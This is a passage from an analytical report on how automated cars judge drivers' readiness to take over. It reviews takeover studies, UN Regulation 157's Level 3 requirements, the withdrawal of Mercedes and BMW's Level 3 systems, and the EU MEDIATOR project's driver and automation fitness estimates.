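Bodily signals can help predict how well a driver will take over. In the AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), 32 people with an average age of 26 played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car and took over several times. The researchers predicted the drivers' performance from eye movements, pupil size, heart rate and skin response (changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, caused by sweat). Skin response was the most useful signal, followed by heart rate. Predictions worked best with data from the last 9 to 14 seconds before the takeover, but *Predicting takeover performance* recommends 3 seconds, so the best window may depend on the experiment.

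*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) examined how such signals and the takeover itself change with the hazard and the driver's mental load. Its 38 drivers came from the same project as the week of sleep ratings. Each was to take over six times, once for each combination of hazard and preceding task. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road or a crashed car in the left lane, and beforehand the driver had no task, a conversation or a spoken memory task. The researchers recorded speed and braking, skin response and heartbeat from a wristband, and blood oxygen at the front of the brain. The drivers also rated their workload.

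Azimi and colleagues compared the conditions statistically rather than labeling drivers "ready" or training a classifier, so they had no training and test drivers to separate. With no task, drivers took about 15 seconds after first using the controls to get past the pedestrian or stop, and about 6.5 seconds less with the crashed car. Either task changed these times by less than a second, and the differences were not statistically significant. Drivers also braked more gently and kept a steadier speed with the crashed car.

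The bodily signals were harder to interpret. Drivers had fewer skin responses with either task than with none, although mental effort usually increases them. They also rated the memory task as less demanding than doing nothing. Azimi and colleagues suggest that waiting for a rare emergency is itself a strain, or that drivers neglected the tasks to watch the road. There may have been fewer skin responses simply because the periods with a task were shorter, since the number of responses per minute did not differ significantly.

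The finding about hazards has weaknesses too. The pedestrian always came before the crashed car, so the drivers had more practice by the time they met the car. A longer manoeuvre also isn't necessarily worse, since stopping for a person in the road can take longer than changing lanes. The experiment is good evidence that the scene affects what drivers do, but weaker evidence that it affects how ready they are.

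### Can a driver be ready for one scene and not another?

How ready a driver needs to be probably depends on the situation. Someone looking up from a book can probably hold the lane on an empty motorway within a few seconds, but may not be able to avoid a sudden obstacle in that time. The spare capacity that Liang and colleagues measured depends partly on the demands of the situation, so it changes with the scene even if the driver's state stays the same. In its earlier report on designing handover experiments, ISO says researchers can find the required level of readiness by testing which levels lead to successful takeovers with a specific system in certain traffic conditions.

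An invented example shows what happens when a score ignores the scene. These are the chances of a safe takeover:

| | Empty motorway | Sudden obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Driver watching the road | 99.9% | 97% |
| Driver reading | 99.5% | 70% |

Let *P*(*s*, *x*) be the chance of a safe takeover by a driver in state *s* in scene *x*, and *q*(*x*) the share of test takeovers that happen in that scene. A score based only on the driver can at best estimate the average,

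*R*(*s*) = Σ *q*(*x*) *P*(*s*, *x*),

where the sum runs over all scenes. If 95% of the test takeovers happen on an empty motorway, the reading driver scores 98%. If half of them involve an obstacle, the same driver scores about 85%. The score therefore depends on the scenes in the test, even though the model has no information about them. A car that accepts drivers above 97% would hand over to the reader in the first case, including when there is an obstacle and the real chance is 70%.

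This alone doesn't rule out a driver-only score. The monitor could rate the driver, and the car could require a higher rating for a harder scene. That works as long as drivers rank in the same order of readiness in every scene.

But the ranking of two drivers can change with the situation. Suppose one driver has both hands on the wheel and is watching a film on the car's screen, while another is watching the road with a laptop on their knees. If the car starts to drift on an empty road, the first driver can steer sooner. If the lane is blocked and there is a car alongside, the second driver already knows about the gap in traffic. No single score ranks the two drivers correctly in both situations, so the monitor would have to report on the driver's hands, eyes and alertness separately, and the car would have to decide which matters most.

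Azimi and colleagues' results don't establish whether this happens in practice. The hazard had much the same effect on the length of the manoeuvre with every task, as it would if the scene changed only the required rating. But the tasks left the drivers' hands and eyes free and barely affected the takeovers, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a change in order.

Estimating the driver's awareness of traffic requires information from the car. A camera can record that the driver checked the left mirror three seconds ago, but only the car's outside sensors can establish whether an overtaking vehicle was already visible then. If it wasn't, the driver doesn't know about it despite having looked in the right place.

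The car can also use this information to help the driver. In a second AAA Foundation experiment, with 12 people, a red box appeared on the side mirror when another vehicle was about to enter the blind spot. Drivers were less likely to collide with a secondary hazard when the box flashed.

### A driver-only score or a scene-dependent one

Simplicity is a strong argument for judging the driver alone. Under a UN rule described in ISO's specification, a Level 2 car that requires hands on the wheel must show a warning after at most 15 seconds without them and sound one after at most 30 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must switch the system off within another 30 seconds. A laboratory can check this with a stopwatch, and the limits are the same for every car and road. A score that also depended on the scene would need much more testing. Ten driver states and 20 scenes make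 200 combinations, and each would need enough drivers to reveal the slow ones.

A driver-only score also keeps working when the car misjudges the road. If dust hides a stopped vehicle from the car, a scene-dependent score may rate the driver as ready because the lane appears empty. Both estimates would then be wrong for the same reason. This is especially serious at Level 2, where the driver must handle hazards the car misses. The safest standard at that level is for the driver to be ready for a hard scene at all times.

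The case for using the scene is stronger at Level 3, because the car can often detect why a takeover is needed. A motorway exit 3 kilometres away and a blocked lane 200 metres ahead place very different demands on the driver. A fixed standard of readiness will either rule out some safe handovers or allow some unsafe ones.

*Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that adjusts the time budget by searching a record of earlier takeovers for similar ones. It compares takeovers by the driver's age, gender, personality and trust in automation, the type and length of the other task, the traffic and the reason for the takeover. It then reuses the time budget from the similar case with the best takeover. The researchers are still testing the idea.

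Some of the proposed rules look unsafe. Choosing the best takeover favours the most capable driver in the record, but the slowest would be a safer guide. If the record has no similar case, the system allows 4 seconds. By the log-normal estimate, about half of the older readers in Li and colleagues' experiment would have needed longer. After a poor takeover, the system adds the driver's actual takeover time to the budget and subtracts the time from the earlier case. Suppose the budget was 8 seconds, the earlier driver took 4, and this one panicked, took over after 2 and swerved. The new budget would be 6 seconds, so a rushed takeover would leave the next driver with less time. The proposal takes account of the scene but doesn't yet use live signs of attention or stress, so the budget doesn't depend on whether the driver is awake.

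A carmaker could combine both approaches by setting a fixed minimum for every driver, such as being awake, in the seat and able to reach the wheel quickly, and letting information about the scene raise that minimum but never lower it. If dust hid the obstacle, the car would lose the extra caution but would still not hand control to a sleeping driver. Regulators could test the minimum without traffic, and use a smaller set of scenes to check that the car requires more of the driver when the driving is harder.

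## Level 3 cars: the UN rule, Mercedes and BMW

The law already sets a fixed minimum for drivers of Level 3 cars on motorways. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car along a motorway while the driver does something else. It sets out what the car must detect about its own limits and what it must check about the driver. The first version took effect in January 2021, and a United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems in Germany but left them out of their updated flagship models in 2026.

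### What the car must detect about itself

The system may drive only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and the two directions of traffic are physically separated. The original speed limit was 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the rule has allowed up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safer place to stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists several proposals from 2025 to amend the rule, so some details of the 2023 version may have changed.

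The car must recognise every situation in which it has to hand over control. A planned event is one known in advance, such as reaching the exit on the route. An unplanned event is one that the designers expect to happen but that can't be predicted for a particular trip, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. The car must issue a takeover request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, or a failure of its own that keeps it from meeting the rule.

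"Every situation" is a demanding standard, but the manufacturer draws up the list of situations, so the car may still miss a limit that nobody thought of. There are many ways for such a system to go wrong. A hazard analysis by Elizebeth and colleagues found 87 potentially unsafe control actions, with causes that included software faults, sensor limits and drivers who relied on the system too much, according to Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*

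The UN rule requires the manufacturer to declare how far ahead the car can reliably recognise an object. The minimum distance rises with speed, from 46 metres at 60 km/h to 75 metres at 90 km/h and 150 metres at 130 km/h. If fog or rain shortens the range, the car has to compensate, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. A car that can recognise objects only 60 metres ahead would have to keep to about 80 km/h. A Level 3 car therefore can't get approval under this rule without some form of degradation detection, which Tesla developed for a Level 2 system.

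The car must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates. Above 65 mph, Ford's BlueCruise left that to the driver and the emergency brakes.

### What it must check about the driver

If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also check that the driver is available, which requires at least two separate signs within the last 30 seconds. The rule's examples are blinking, eye closure, a deliberate movement of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can operate. If there are fewer than two signs, the car must warn the driver at once, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a takeover request.

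These limits allow a fairly slow response to sleep. Suppose a driver nods off just after showing both signs. The car may take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, warn the driver for 15 seconds and wait another 10 seconds after the request before it starts to stop. At 90 km/h, it covers almost 1.4 kilometres in those 55 seconds. A manufacturer can build a faster system, and Euro NCAP's protocol for sleeping drivers allows only about 11 seconds. But a Level 3 car is still driving itself during this time, so the delay does harm only if the car also meets a situation it can't handle alone.

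A driver who is reading a novel easily passes the availability check, as Level 3 intends. The rule is stricter about the takeover itself. When the driver grasps the wheel in response to a request, the car may switch the system off only after confirming that the driver is attentive, which means that the driver's eyes are mainly on the road ahead or the mirrors, or the head is turned towards the driving task. This sensibly guards against a reflexive grab at the wheel. A driver who holds the wheel and deliberately presses the off button gets control without this check.

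Two smaller requirements also help the driver. When the car issues a takeover request, it must stop any film or e-mail on its own screens, though it can't do this on a phone in the driver's hand. And when the system switches off, the car must not drop into a lower level of automation that keeps steering or controlling speed, which should prevent some of the mode confusion that SWOV describes.

### Two handovers, second by second

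After a takeover request, the car must keep driving. Within 4 seconds it has to make the request more urgent and add a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. The car may start the manoeuvre immediately only if there is a severe failure.

For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. If the car keeps its speed *v* for 10 seconds and then brakes at a rate *a*, the request has to come at least

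10*v* + *v*² / (2*a*)

before the event. The rule tells manufacturers to aim for no more than 4 metres per second of braking every second. At that rate, the distance is about 200 metres at 60 km/h, 330 metres at 90 km/h and 520 metres at 130 km/h.

In an invented example, two cars are travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, and neither driver responds. One car is approaching the end of the motorway section where it may drive itself. The other detects a fallen load blocking its lane 75 metres ahead, the shortest detection range the rule allows at this speed.

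| Seconds after the request | Planned: the section ends | Unplanned: a load blocks the lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 340 metres to go; the car issues the request and blanks its screens | 75 metres to go; the car issues the request and blanks its screens |
| 0.3 | Still driving at 90 km/h | Starts to brake by 5 metres per second every second |
| 4 | 240 metres to go; the request becomes more urgent | Down to 23 km/h; the request becomes more urgent |
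| 5.3 | Still driving at 90 km/h | Stops 5 metres short of the load |
| 10 | 90 metres to go; the car switches on its hazard lights and starts to brake | Already stationary, with its hazard lights on |
| 16.3 | Stops 12 metres before the section ends | Stationary |

If the driver in the planned case takes over after 5 seconds, 215 metres remain, or more than 8 seconds at that speed. If the driver needs more than 10 seconds, the car would already be braking to a stop.

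In the unplanned case, the load is only 3 seconds away when the car detects it. The rule's 10 seconds are the minimum time the car must wait for the driver to take over, and a hazard can be closer than that. The car therefore has to avoid the load almost entirely by itself, and the driver takes over afterwards, from a standstill.

Fog or heavy rain is harder than the fallen load in one respect, because the car may have to keep driving for 10 seconds and then stop in conditions it has just judged too bad to drive in. It can slow down in the meantime, which helps a lot. But if the fog came on gradually and the car was late to detect it, as NHTSA suspects happened in the Tesla crashes, the car will be driving with poor vision while nobody else is watching the road.

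### How Mercedes and BMW narrowed the task

Mercedes offered Drive Pilot in the S-Class and the EQS. heise's *Autonomous Driving* dates the system's introduction to 2022, while electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* dates it to 2021. From the end of 2024, German approval allowed it to drive at up to 95 km/h. BMW introduced its Personal Pilot L3 in the 7 Series in March 2024 for an extra €6,000. It worked at up to 60 km/h.

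Both systems drove only on motorways with separated carriageways. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* describes how Personal Pilot compared a detailed, regularly updated map with precise satellite positioning and data from cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors and a lidar. The map made the simplest part of the fitness estimate very reliable, because the system could identify where the permitted stretch of road ended long before the car got there.

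The low speed helped even more. A car that slows by 5 metres per second every second stops in 28 metres from 60 km/h, compared with 130 metres from 130 km/h. So its sensors don't have to identify a distant dark shape as a stopped vehicle, which Ford's cars failed to do. On a road without pedestrians, the car is also much less likely to meet someone like the woman Uber's software misclassified.

Bazilinskyy and colleagues list bad weather, roadworks, tunnels, merging lanes and night-time as outside the ODD of such systems. But BMW said that Personal Pilot worked reliably in the dark and was the first such system to do so. Lidar supplies its own light, so it doesn't depend on daylight as a camera does.

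BMW didn't ask drivers to watch the road, and let them edit e-mails, get absorbed in phone calls or watch videos on the central display. They had to be ready to drive again whenever the traffic required it or the suitable stretch of road ended. The car alerted them with visual and acoustic signals and came to a controlled stop if they didn't respond. Mercedes's system had a similar scope and didn't require drivers to watch the road either. heise describes the appeal of both systems as watching a film or reading a book in slow traffic.

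A narrow ODD makes it easier to judge whether the car can keep driving itself, but the car also leaves a narrow ODD more often. Bazilinskyy and colleagues say that current systems allow only brief periods of inattention between frequent takeover requests. Mercedes and BMW therefore made the car easier to judge but shifted some of the burden to the driver, who has to be ready to take over more often.

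### Eight driving assessors in a simulated Level 3 car

In November 2024, Bazilinskyy and colleagues studied how experts use such a system in real Dutch traffic jams. The eight participants worked for the CBR, the Dutch driver licensing authority, where they assess driving and train new examiners. Each sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition that hid the professional driver who drove the whole time. They had a live view of the road on a screen, two monitors that served as mirrors, and a steering wheel that copied the movements of the real one.

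When traffic slowed to 60 km/h or less, participants could switch on the automation, which they knew was simulated, by pressing two buttons on the wheel. The researchers told them they didn't need to keep their hands on the wheel or their eyes on the road, but had to be ready to take over, and asked them to think aloud. An experimenter with a concealed keyboard issued the takeover requests, for example before a tunnel or when the gap to the car ahead grew beyond 5 seconds.

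Most of them hardly used their freedom to look away. They kept checking the mirrors and watching the traffic, although one briefly looked at his phone. Over nearly 10 hours in total, they received 84 requests to take over, about one every 7 minutes, and also took over 43 times without a request, often because the simulated system left large gaps or drove too slowly for the traffic around it.

They also wanted to know the reason for a takeover request. When a request came with no visible danger, several of them searched the scene for a cause or wondered what they had done wrong. The UN rule requires a picture of hands on a steering wheel but makes explanatory text optional. Drivers need to look first at different things for "motorway ends" and "object in lane", so adding a short reason seems an easy improvement, as long as the driver can take it in without staring at the display.

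Eight people are too few to show how common this vigilance is, even among assessors. If all eight count as attentive, the true share of assessors who would look away could still plausibly be as high as 31%. Assessors are also an unusual group. One participant attributed his alertness to his profession, and another said that ordinary drivers would probably check the mirrors less. Talking aloud about the traffic and getting a request every 7 minutes also make the traffic hard to ignore. The experimenters decided when to issue the requests, and didn't all do so in the same way, so the number of requests doesn't show how often a real product would make them.

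The participants never drove, because pressing the buttons changed only the display. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether they would have steered or braked well after a request. It does show what experienced judges of driving consider good practice. Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that driving tests for Level 3 should check whether candidates scan all around the car, look for the reason for a request, take over early when traffic requires it and confirm which mode the car is in.

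That standard is high and partly odd. If a licensing authority expects drivers to supervise a Level 3 car much as they would a Level 2 car, they get little of what they paid for. The researchers compare drivers to pilots, who must master flying by hand before they train on advanced autopilots. This comparison suggests that a driver would have to show the skill only once, in the test, and could then read a book while the car drives.

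### Why the makers withdrew

Mercedes removed Drive Pilot from its options when it updated the S-Class, and BMW did the same with Personal Pilot in the 7 Series update planned for late April 2026. BMW's reasons included limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, and heise reports a lack of interest in the Mercedes system too. Electrive points to the cost of lidar and the few situations in which the systems worked, since even on a motorway they couldn't drive at normal cruising speed.

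The €6,000 price was hard to justify. A hypothetical commuter who spends 20 minutes in motorway jams on each of 220 days a year could use the system for about 290 hours in four years, at roughly €20 an hour. With 10 minutes a day, the cost would be about €40 an hour. BMW's Level 2 alternative costs €1,450 in the iX3 and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they must keep their eyes on the road.

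None of these reasons involves crashes or drivers who failed to take over. Bazilinskyy and colleagues believe that frequent requests and the difficulty of keeping drivers suitably engaged contributed to the commercial setbacks. That is plausible, because a system that keeps interrupting its owner is worth less to them, but the researchers give no sales or usage data. The withdrawals are good evidence that few people wanted this product at this price, but very weak evidence about whether the handovers were safe.

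The cars should hold better evidence. The UN rule requires a recorder that logs every minimal risk manoeuvre, every time the system switches off, and every takeover request with its cause (a planned event, an unplanned event, a failure or an unavailable driver). Timestamps may be off by a second, so the logs can't give a precise takeover time, but they can be used to find drivers who took 9 seconds or never responded. National law decides who may see the data. A public summary of the logs from both makers would show far more about real handovers than their sales figures do.

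### The argument for skipping Level 3

At Level 3, nobody supervises the car, but the driver must be ready to take over within seconds. A carmaker can avoid this combination by having the driver keep watching, as at Level 2, or by not needing the driver to take over, as at Level 4.

Mercedes and BMW have both gone back to Level 2 for now. Mercedes's replacement is MB.Drive Assist Pro, which steers from door to door under the driver's supervision. It was due to reach selected California cities in an early access programme in December 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. *Why L2++ might be the bridge between hype and reality* (Partridge, 2026), an analyst comment for Just Auto, presents advanced Level 2 as a possible step towards autonomy. The safety argument is that a driver who is watching can catch a hazard the car has missed, without waiting for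 a request to take over. UN Regulation 171 builds on the same idea, stating that Level 2 systems assist the driver but never replace them (EUR-Lex).

But this doesn't remove the problem of judging the driver, and arguably makes it harder, because the driver has to be ready every second, not just after a takeover request. The Ford crashes and Pipkorn's Level 2 test show that drivers can fail to be ready even when they appear attentive.

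Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that some makers plan to go straight to Level 4. That removes the need to judge the driver, but the car still has to recognise all of its own limits, with no driver to make up for a mistake.

Supporters of Level 3 can also reply that the argument overstates how much a car approved under the UN rule depends on its driver. The rule requires a minimal risk manoeuvre, which SAE International's definition of Level 3 doesn't. In a jam at 60 km/h, such a car is close to a Level 4 car limited to a few roads, because it can stop by itself and needs the driver mainly to continue the trip.

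This reply works well at low speed and less well on an open motorway. In a jam, a car that stops in its lane only holds up people who were barely moving. On a fast road at night, another car could crash into it, as the two Fords crashed into stationary vehicles. The UN rule requires faster cars to be able to change lanes for this reason, but the hard shoulder may be missing or the next lane full. So the case for skipping Level 3 is weakest in slow traffic, where few customers were willing to pay for it, and strongest at the higher speeds that would make it worth buying.

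### Level 3 after the withdrawals

Carmakers in China are now aiming for those higher speeds. BYD has a permit to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h and has put several cars on the road, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). Volkswagen received a test permit in Hefei in October 2026 and wants its technology ready in 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, stresses that this permit doesn't allow the company to sell Level 3 cars.

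China granted its first conditional approvals for Level 3 vehicles in December 2025 and is working on a second batch, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). In August 2026 it released its first mandatory safety standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, according to TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026). In the United States, General Motors plans to introduce a system that lets drivers look away from the road, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, as Walford reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

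The United Nations' rules also cover Level 3. In June 2026, its vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, which require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They are a global technical regulation and a parallel UN Regulation, No. 185. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security software company Autocrypt, explains that they distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from those that don't. If a feature needs one, the car must check that this person is ready before it transfers control, and must bring itself to a safe state if nobody is available or responds.

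Regulation 157 sets its minimum requirements in seconds and metres. The new rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety case (an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe) and on monitoring the cars once they are in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the working group described the new rules as relying less on strict tests with pass marks. Manufacturers can therefore use a better measure of readiness than two signs in 30 seconds, but their claims are harder to compare.

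The drafters also considered where a driver should have looked to be ready to take over. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records an April 2026 proposal that divides the relevant area into the windscreen, the side windows, the three mirrors and the instrument display. Depending on the feature and the driving situation, the driver might need to have checked only one of these zones or several.

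## The MEDIATOR project: one system that judges both car and driver

UN Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to check its own limits and its driver separately. From May 2019 to April 2023, the EU research project MEDIATOR tried to measure car and driver on one scale and recommend whichever was fitter to drive. SWOV coordinated the project, whose partners included universities, carmakers and suppliers. The partners built six prototypes (two driving simulators, a virtual reality set-up, a computer simulation and two cars) and tested them with more than 200 people, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the EU's summary of the project's final year.

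### Four modules and a common unit

The system has four modules. One monitors the driver and another monitors the automation. The third, the decision logic, compares the two. It recommends changes between manual and automated driving, triggers warnings to a distracted or tired driver, and can start an emergency action if the driver doesn't respond. The fourth, the interface, shows the driver the current mode and how long it will last.

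Tiredness and bad lane markings have no common unit, so MEDIATOR converts both into time. For whichever party is driving, it estimates the time to unfitness, which is how long until that party can no longer drive safely. For the other party, it estimates the time to fitness, which is how long until that party could drive safely. A handover to the driver is feasible if the car's time to unfitness is longer than the driver's time to fitness plus a margin. This is the condition *B* > *D* + *m* from the start of the report, with both times estimated during the drive.

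Suppose the car will become unfit to drive in 90 seconds. A driver who is reading messages might be fit in 10 seconds, so the car has plenty of time to request a takeover. A driver who has fallen asleep might need several minutes, so the car has to wake the driver at once and prepare to stop by itself. The system also makes this comparison while the driver is steering, and suggests switching on the automation if the driver becomes distracted on a road where the car could drive itself.

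Time is easy to compare and display, but it doesn't measure how well either party drives. If the car and the driver will both stay fit for another 10 minutes, their times are equal even if one party is ten times as likely to crash as the other. The comparison is fair only if the limit of fitness represents the same risk for both. MEDIATOR based the driver's limits on research into glances and sleepiness, and the car's limits mainly on when its automation was available. There is no particular reason to expect those limits to represent the same risk.

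### The driver's side: glances and heartbeats

The driver's two times depend on distraction and fatigue, according to Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* (2021). Cameras track the driver's eyes and body to detect distraction, and the fatigue estimate combines camera images with physiological measurements. The system was also meant to judge the driver's comfort from facial expressions.

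*Results of the on-road studies* (Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues, 2023) describes how this worked in the cars. To detect distraction, the system used an existing algorithm called AttenD, which gives the driver a buffer of 2 seconds. The buffer drains while the driver looks away from the road and refills when they look back. The driver gets an extra second when looking at a mirror or the instrument cluster. When the buffer is empty, the driver counts as distracted. The time left in the buffer is already a time to unfitness, because it is how much longer the driver may look away.

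A buffer avoids the flaw in Ford's timer, which reset completely after a 0.2-second glance at the road. Suppose AttenD had been monitoring the driver in San Antonio, with a buffer that was full 5 seconds before impact and refilled as fast as it drained. His first look at the screen would have used up 1.4 seconds, and the glance at the road would have restored only 0.4. The buffer would have run out during his next look at the screen, 2.2 seconds before impact. That would have been too late to stop, but Ford's system gave no alert in those 5 seconds. AttenD would also have reacted about 3 seconds sooner to the long look that set off Ford's last alert. But it would probably have made the same mistake as Ford's camera in Philadelphia, because it also relies on gaze direction.

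To estimate fatigue, the system used a chest strap that measured small variations in the driver's heartbeat and a trained model that used them to predict the driver's rating on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale every five minutes. But in the main driver study, an experimenter in the back seat triggered the fatigue warnings by hand, relying partly on the drivers' own ratings. The study therefore tested how people respond to the warnings, not whether the car can determine when to give them.

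Time to fitness also differs greatly between distraction and fatigue. A distracted driver can look up within a second or two. Fiorentino and colleagues note that only sleep relieves tiredness caused by lack of sleep, so a driver coming off a night shift could need hours.

### The car's side: a score from 0 to 5

De Campos, Knauss and colleagues (2024), in *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation*, describe the estimate of automation fitness. They built it for Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system in a Volvo XC90, and treated Pilot Assist as a black box. They recorded 20 hours of driving on a 60-kilometre route in Sweden and examined the conditions in which the system was available. They then gave each road condition a coefficient between 0 and 1, based partly on these data and partly on engineering judgement. The score is

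*A* = 5 × *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ,

where each *x* is the coefficient for one condition.

| Condition | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Urban road, roundabout, turn onto another road, or no visible centre marking | 0 |
| Sharp curve | 0.5 |
| Roadworks, or heavy rain | 0.75 |
| Light rain, or congestion | 0.83 |
| Intersection, or a missing left or right lane marking | 0.98 |
| Ambiguous lane markings | 0.99 |
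| Main highway, clear weather, or free-flowing traffic | 1 |

The automation counts as fit if its score reaches a threshold, normally 3.76. In light rain with everything else ideal, the score is 5 × 0.83 = 4.15, so the automation is fit. If there is also congestion, the score is 5 × 0.83 × 0.83 = 3.44, and the automation is unfit. Roadworks alone give a score of 3.75, which is 0.01 below the threshold.

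De Campos and colleagues also defined a conservative threshold of 4.95, at which one missing lane marking makes the car unfit, and an optimistic threshold of 1.99, at which the car is still fit on a sharp curve in light rain.

Multiplying the coefficients means that a single zero rules out automation, which is sensible for a roundabout. But it also means that congestion lowers the calculated fitness by the same proportion in rain as in dry weather. Congestion slows the car, so it might make rain easier to handle. The original recordings offer little evidence on this, because most were made in dry weather and light traffic.

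The score also has no meaning outside this scale. A score of 4.15, for example, means only that the car is above the threshold. MEDIATOR originally planned to base the score on how often the automation switches off or the driver overrides it, so that each score would stand for a number of such events per hour, which engineers could check.

To turn scores into times, the software divides the route into 10-metre segments and looks up the conditions on each one. It finds the distance to the next point where the automation becomes fit or unfit, and divides that distance by the expected speed. If the automation becomes unfit in 3 kilometres and the car is travelling at 100 km/h, the time to unfitness is 108 seconds. The software also takes the condition with the lowest coefficient as the reason for the change. A car could show the driver this reason, as the Dutch driving assessors wanted their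 simulated Level 3 system to do.

Connected Automated Driving's *MEDIATOR behind the scenes* (2022) describes a plan to add live traffic and weather reports from online services, and to give best-case and worst-case times alongside the most likely one. The test car did not have the live reports, and De Campos and colleagues tested weather and traffic data only in simulation. The car therefore could not have made the calculation for light rain and congestion during the road trial. It relied on stored route information, including roadworks, and on whether Pilot Assist was detecting the lane.

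### Seven drivers and 70 hours on the road

For the road trial, De Campos and colleagues chose a second Swedish route with city streets, rural roads and a motorway. Seven employees of Veoneer, Zenseact and Autoliv, companies that worked on the project, each drove it ten times. Each drive took about an hour, for a total of 70 hours.

The software almost always predicted correctly whether the automation would be available on this route. The F1-score was 0.994 for stretches where the automation was available and 0.981 for those where it wasn't. The figures behind these scores imply that the automation was available in about three quarters of the test data, so a program that always predicted "available" would have been right only about 75% of the time. The software's most dangerous error was to predict that the automation would be available when it wasn't, which happened in 2.5% of the unavailable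 cases.

The predicted times were less precise. De Campos and colleagues compared the first prediction for each stretch of road with the time the car took to reach the end of it. Most predictions were within 20 seconds, and the largest errors were about 60 seconds. The system gave drivers their first notice 30 seconds before the predicted end of automation. If that prediction were 20 seconds too late, the driver would have only 10 seconds left, and if it were 60 seconds too late, the notice would come 30 seconds after the automation had ended.

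De Campos and colleagues reply that the estimates become more accurate as the car approaches the limit. The first prediction could cover up to 10 minutes, and the longest stretches had the largest errors, but the software kept updating the predicted time. This reply works well for errors in the expected speed. If a car travels 5% slower than expected, a 10-minute prediction is off by about 30 seconds and a 30-second prediction by about 1.5 seconds.

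Map errors don't shrink this way. If the map places the end of the usable stretch 300 metres too far along the road, the prediction stays wrong by 300 metres, or about 11 seconds at 100 km/h, until the car gets there. De Campos and colleagues don't report the error at the moment of the 30-second notice, which would be the most useful figure for a handover. But the drivers considered the displayed times very accurate, which suggests that large errors were rare by then.

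Drivers typically switched off the automation 20 to 25 seconds before it would have become unavailable, or 5 to 10 seconds after the first notice. De Campos and colleagues conclude that such early notices can be useful in practice. However, each driver also made one drive without notices or time budgets, and Fiorentino and colleagues found that the median takeover came at about the same point, although the timing varied more. That drive was everyone's fifth on the route, so they may have remembered where the automation ended. The notices would probably have mattered more on an unfamiliar road.

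### What counted as a correct prediction

The F1-scores measure how well the software predicted whether Pilot Assist was available. De Campos and colleagues counted it as available in any conditions where it had signalled at least once that it was, except those they considered unsuitable, such as urban roads. A prediction was correct if it matched this standard. The scores don't measure safe driving, because nobody checked whether Pilot Assist would have driven well on each stretch.

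The three crashes examined in detail earlier show why this matters. Uber's system was driving and reporting no fault when it approached the pedestrian in Tempe, and BlueCruise was active when the two Fords hit stationary vehicles. A program that predicted "available" at those moments would have been counted as correct each time.

MEDIATOR's original definition of degraded performance was much better suited to safety because it included shutdowns, crashes, and cases where the driver overrode the automation for doing something inappropriate. Seven drivers in 70 hours could not have provided useful data on crashes. They could have provided some on overrides, though overrides are hard to interpret.

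Another reason for caution is that the researchers repeatedly corrected the route data, because the software was sensitive to errors in matching the car's position to the map and in labelling the road. De Campos and colleagues acknowledge that these corrections may explain the high scores, and say they weren't trying to demonstrate accuracy on new roads. A fair test of accuracy on new roads would use a third route, with no corrections after the first drive.

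The trial therefore gives good evidence that a car can predict the end of a well-mapped stretch, much as BMW's Level 3 system did, but little evidence about failures that can't be predicted from a map. Two of the seven drivers complained of repeated shutdowns during the later drives. One said the system "just turns off and I don't know why".

### The 40% reduction in distraction

CORDIS reports that MEDIATOR could reduce driver distraction by up to 40%. The figure matches a result from a study near Linköping, Sweden. In that study, 50 people each made two trips of about an hour in a modified Jeep. A professional driver controlled the car from the right-hand seat, while the participant sat on the left and treated the car as automated. One trip used the full MEDIATOR interface, and the other used a simpler one with no distraction warnings or time budgets. Thirteen participants came straight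 from a night shift.

The distraction result comes from about the first seven minutes, when participants were supposed to watch the road, as at Level 2. They also had a touchscreen task, finding an upward-pointing arrow among 25. Fiorentino and colleagues had usable data from 27 people. The median share of time they spent distracted fell from 1.12% with the simpler interface to 0.67% with MEDIATOR, a 40% reduction.

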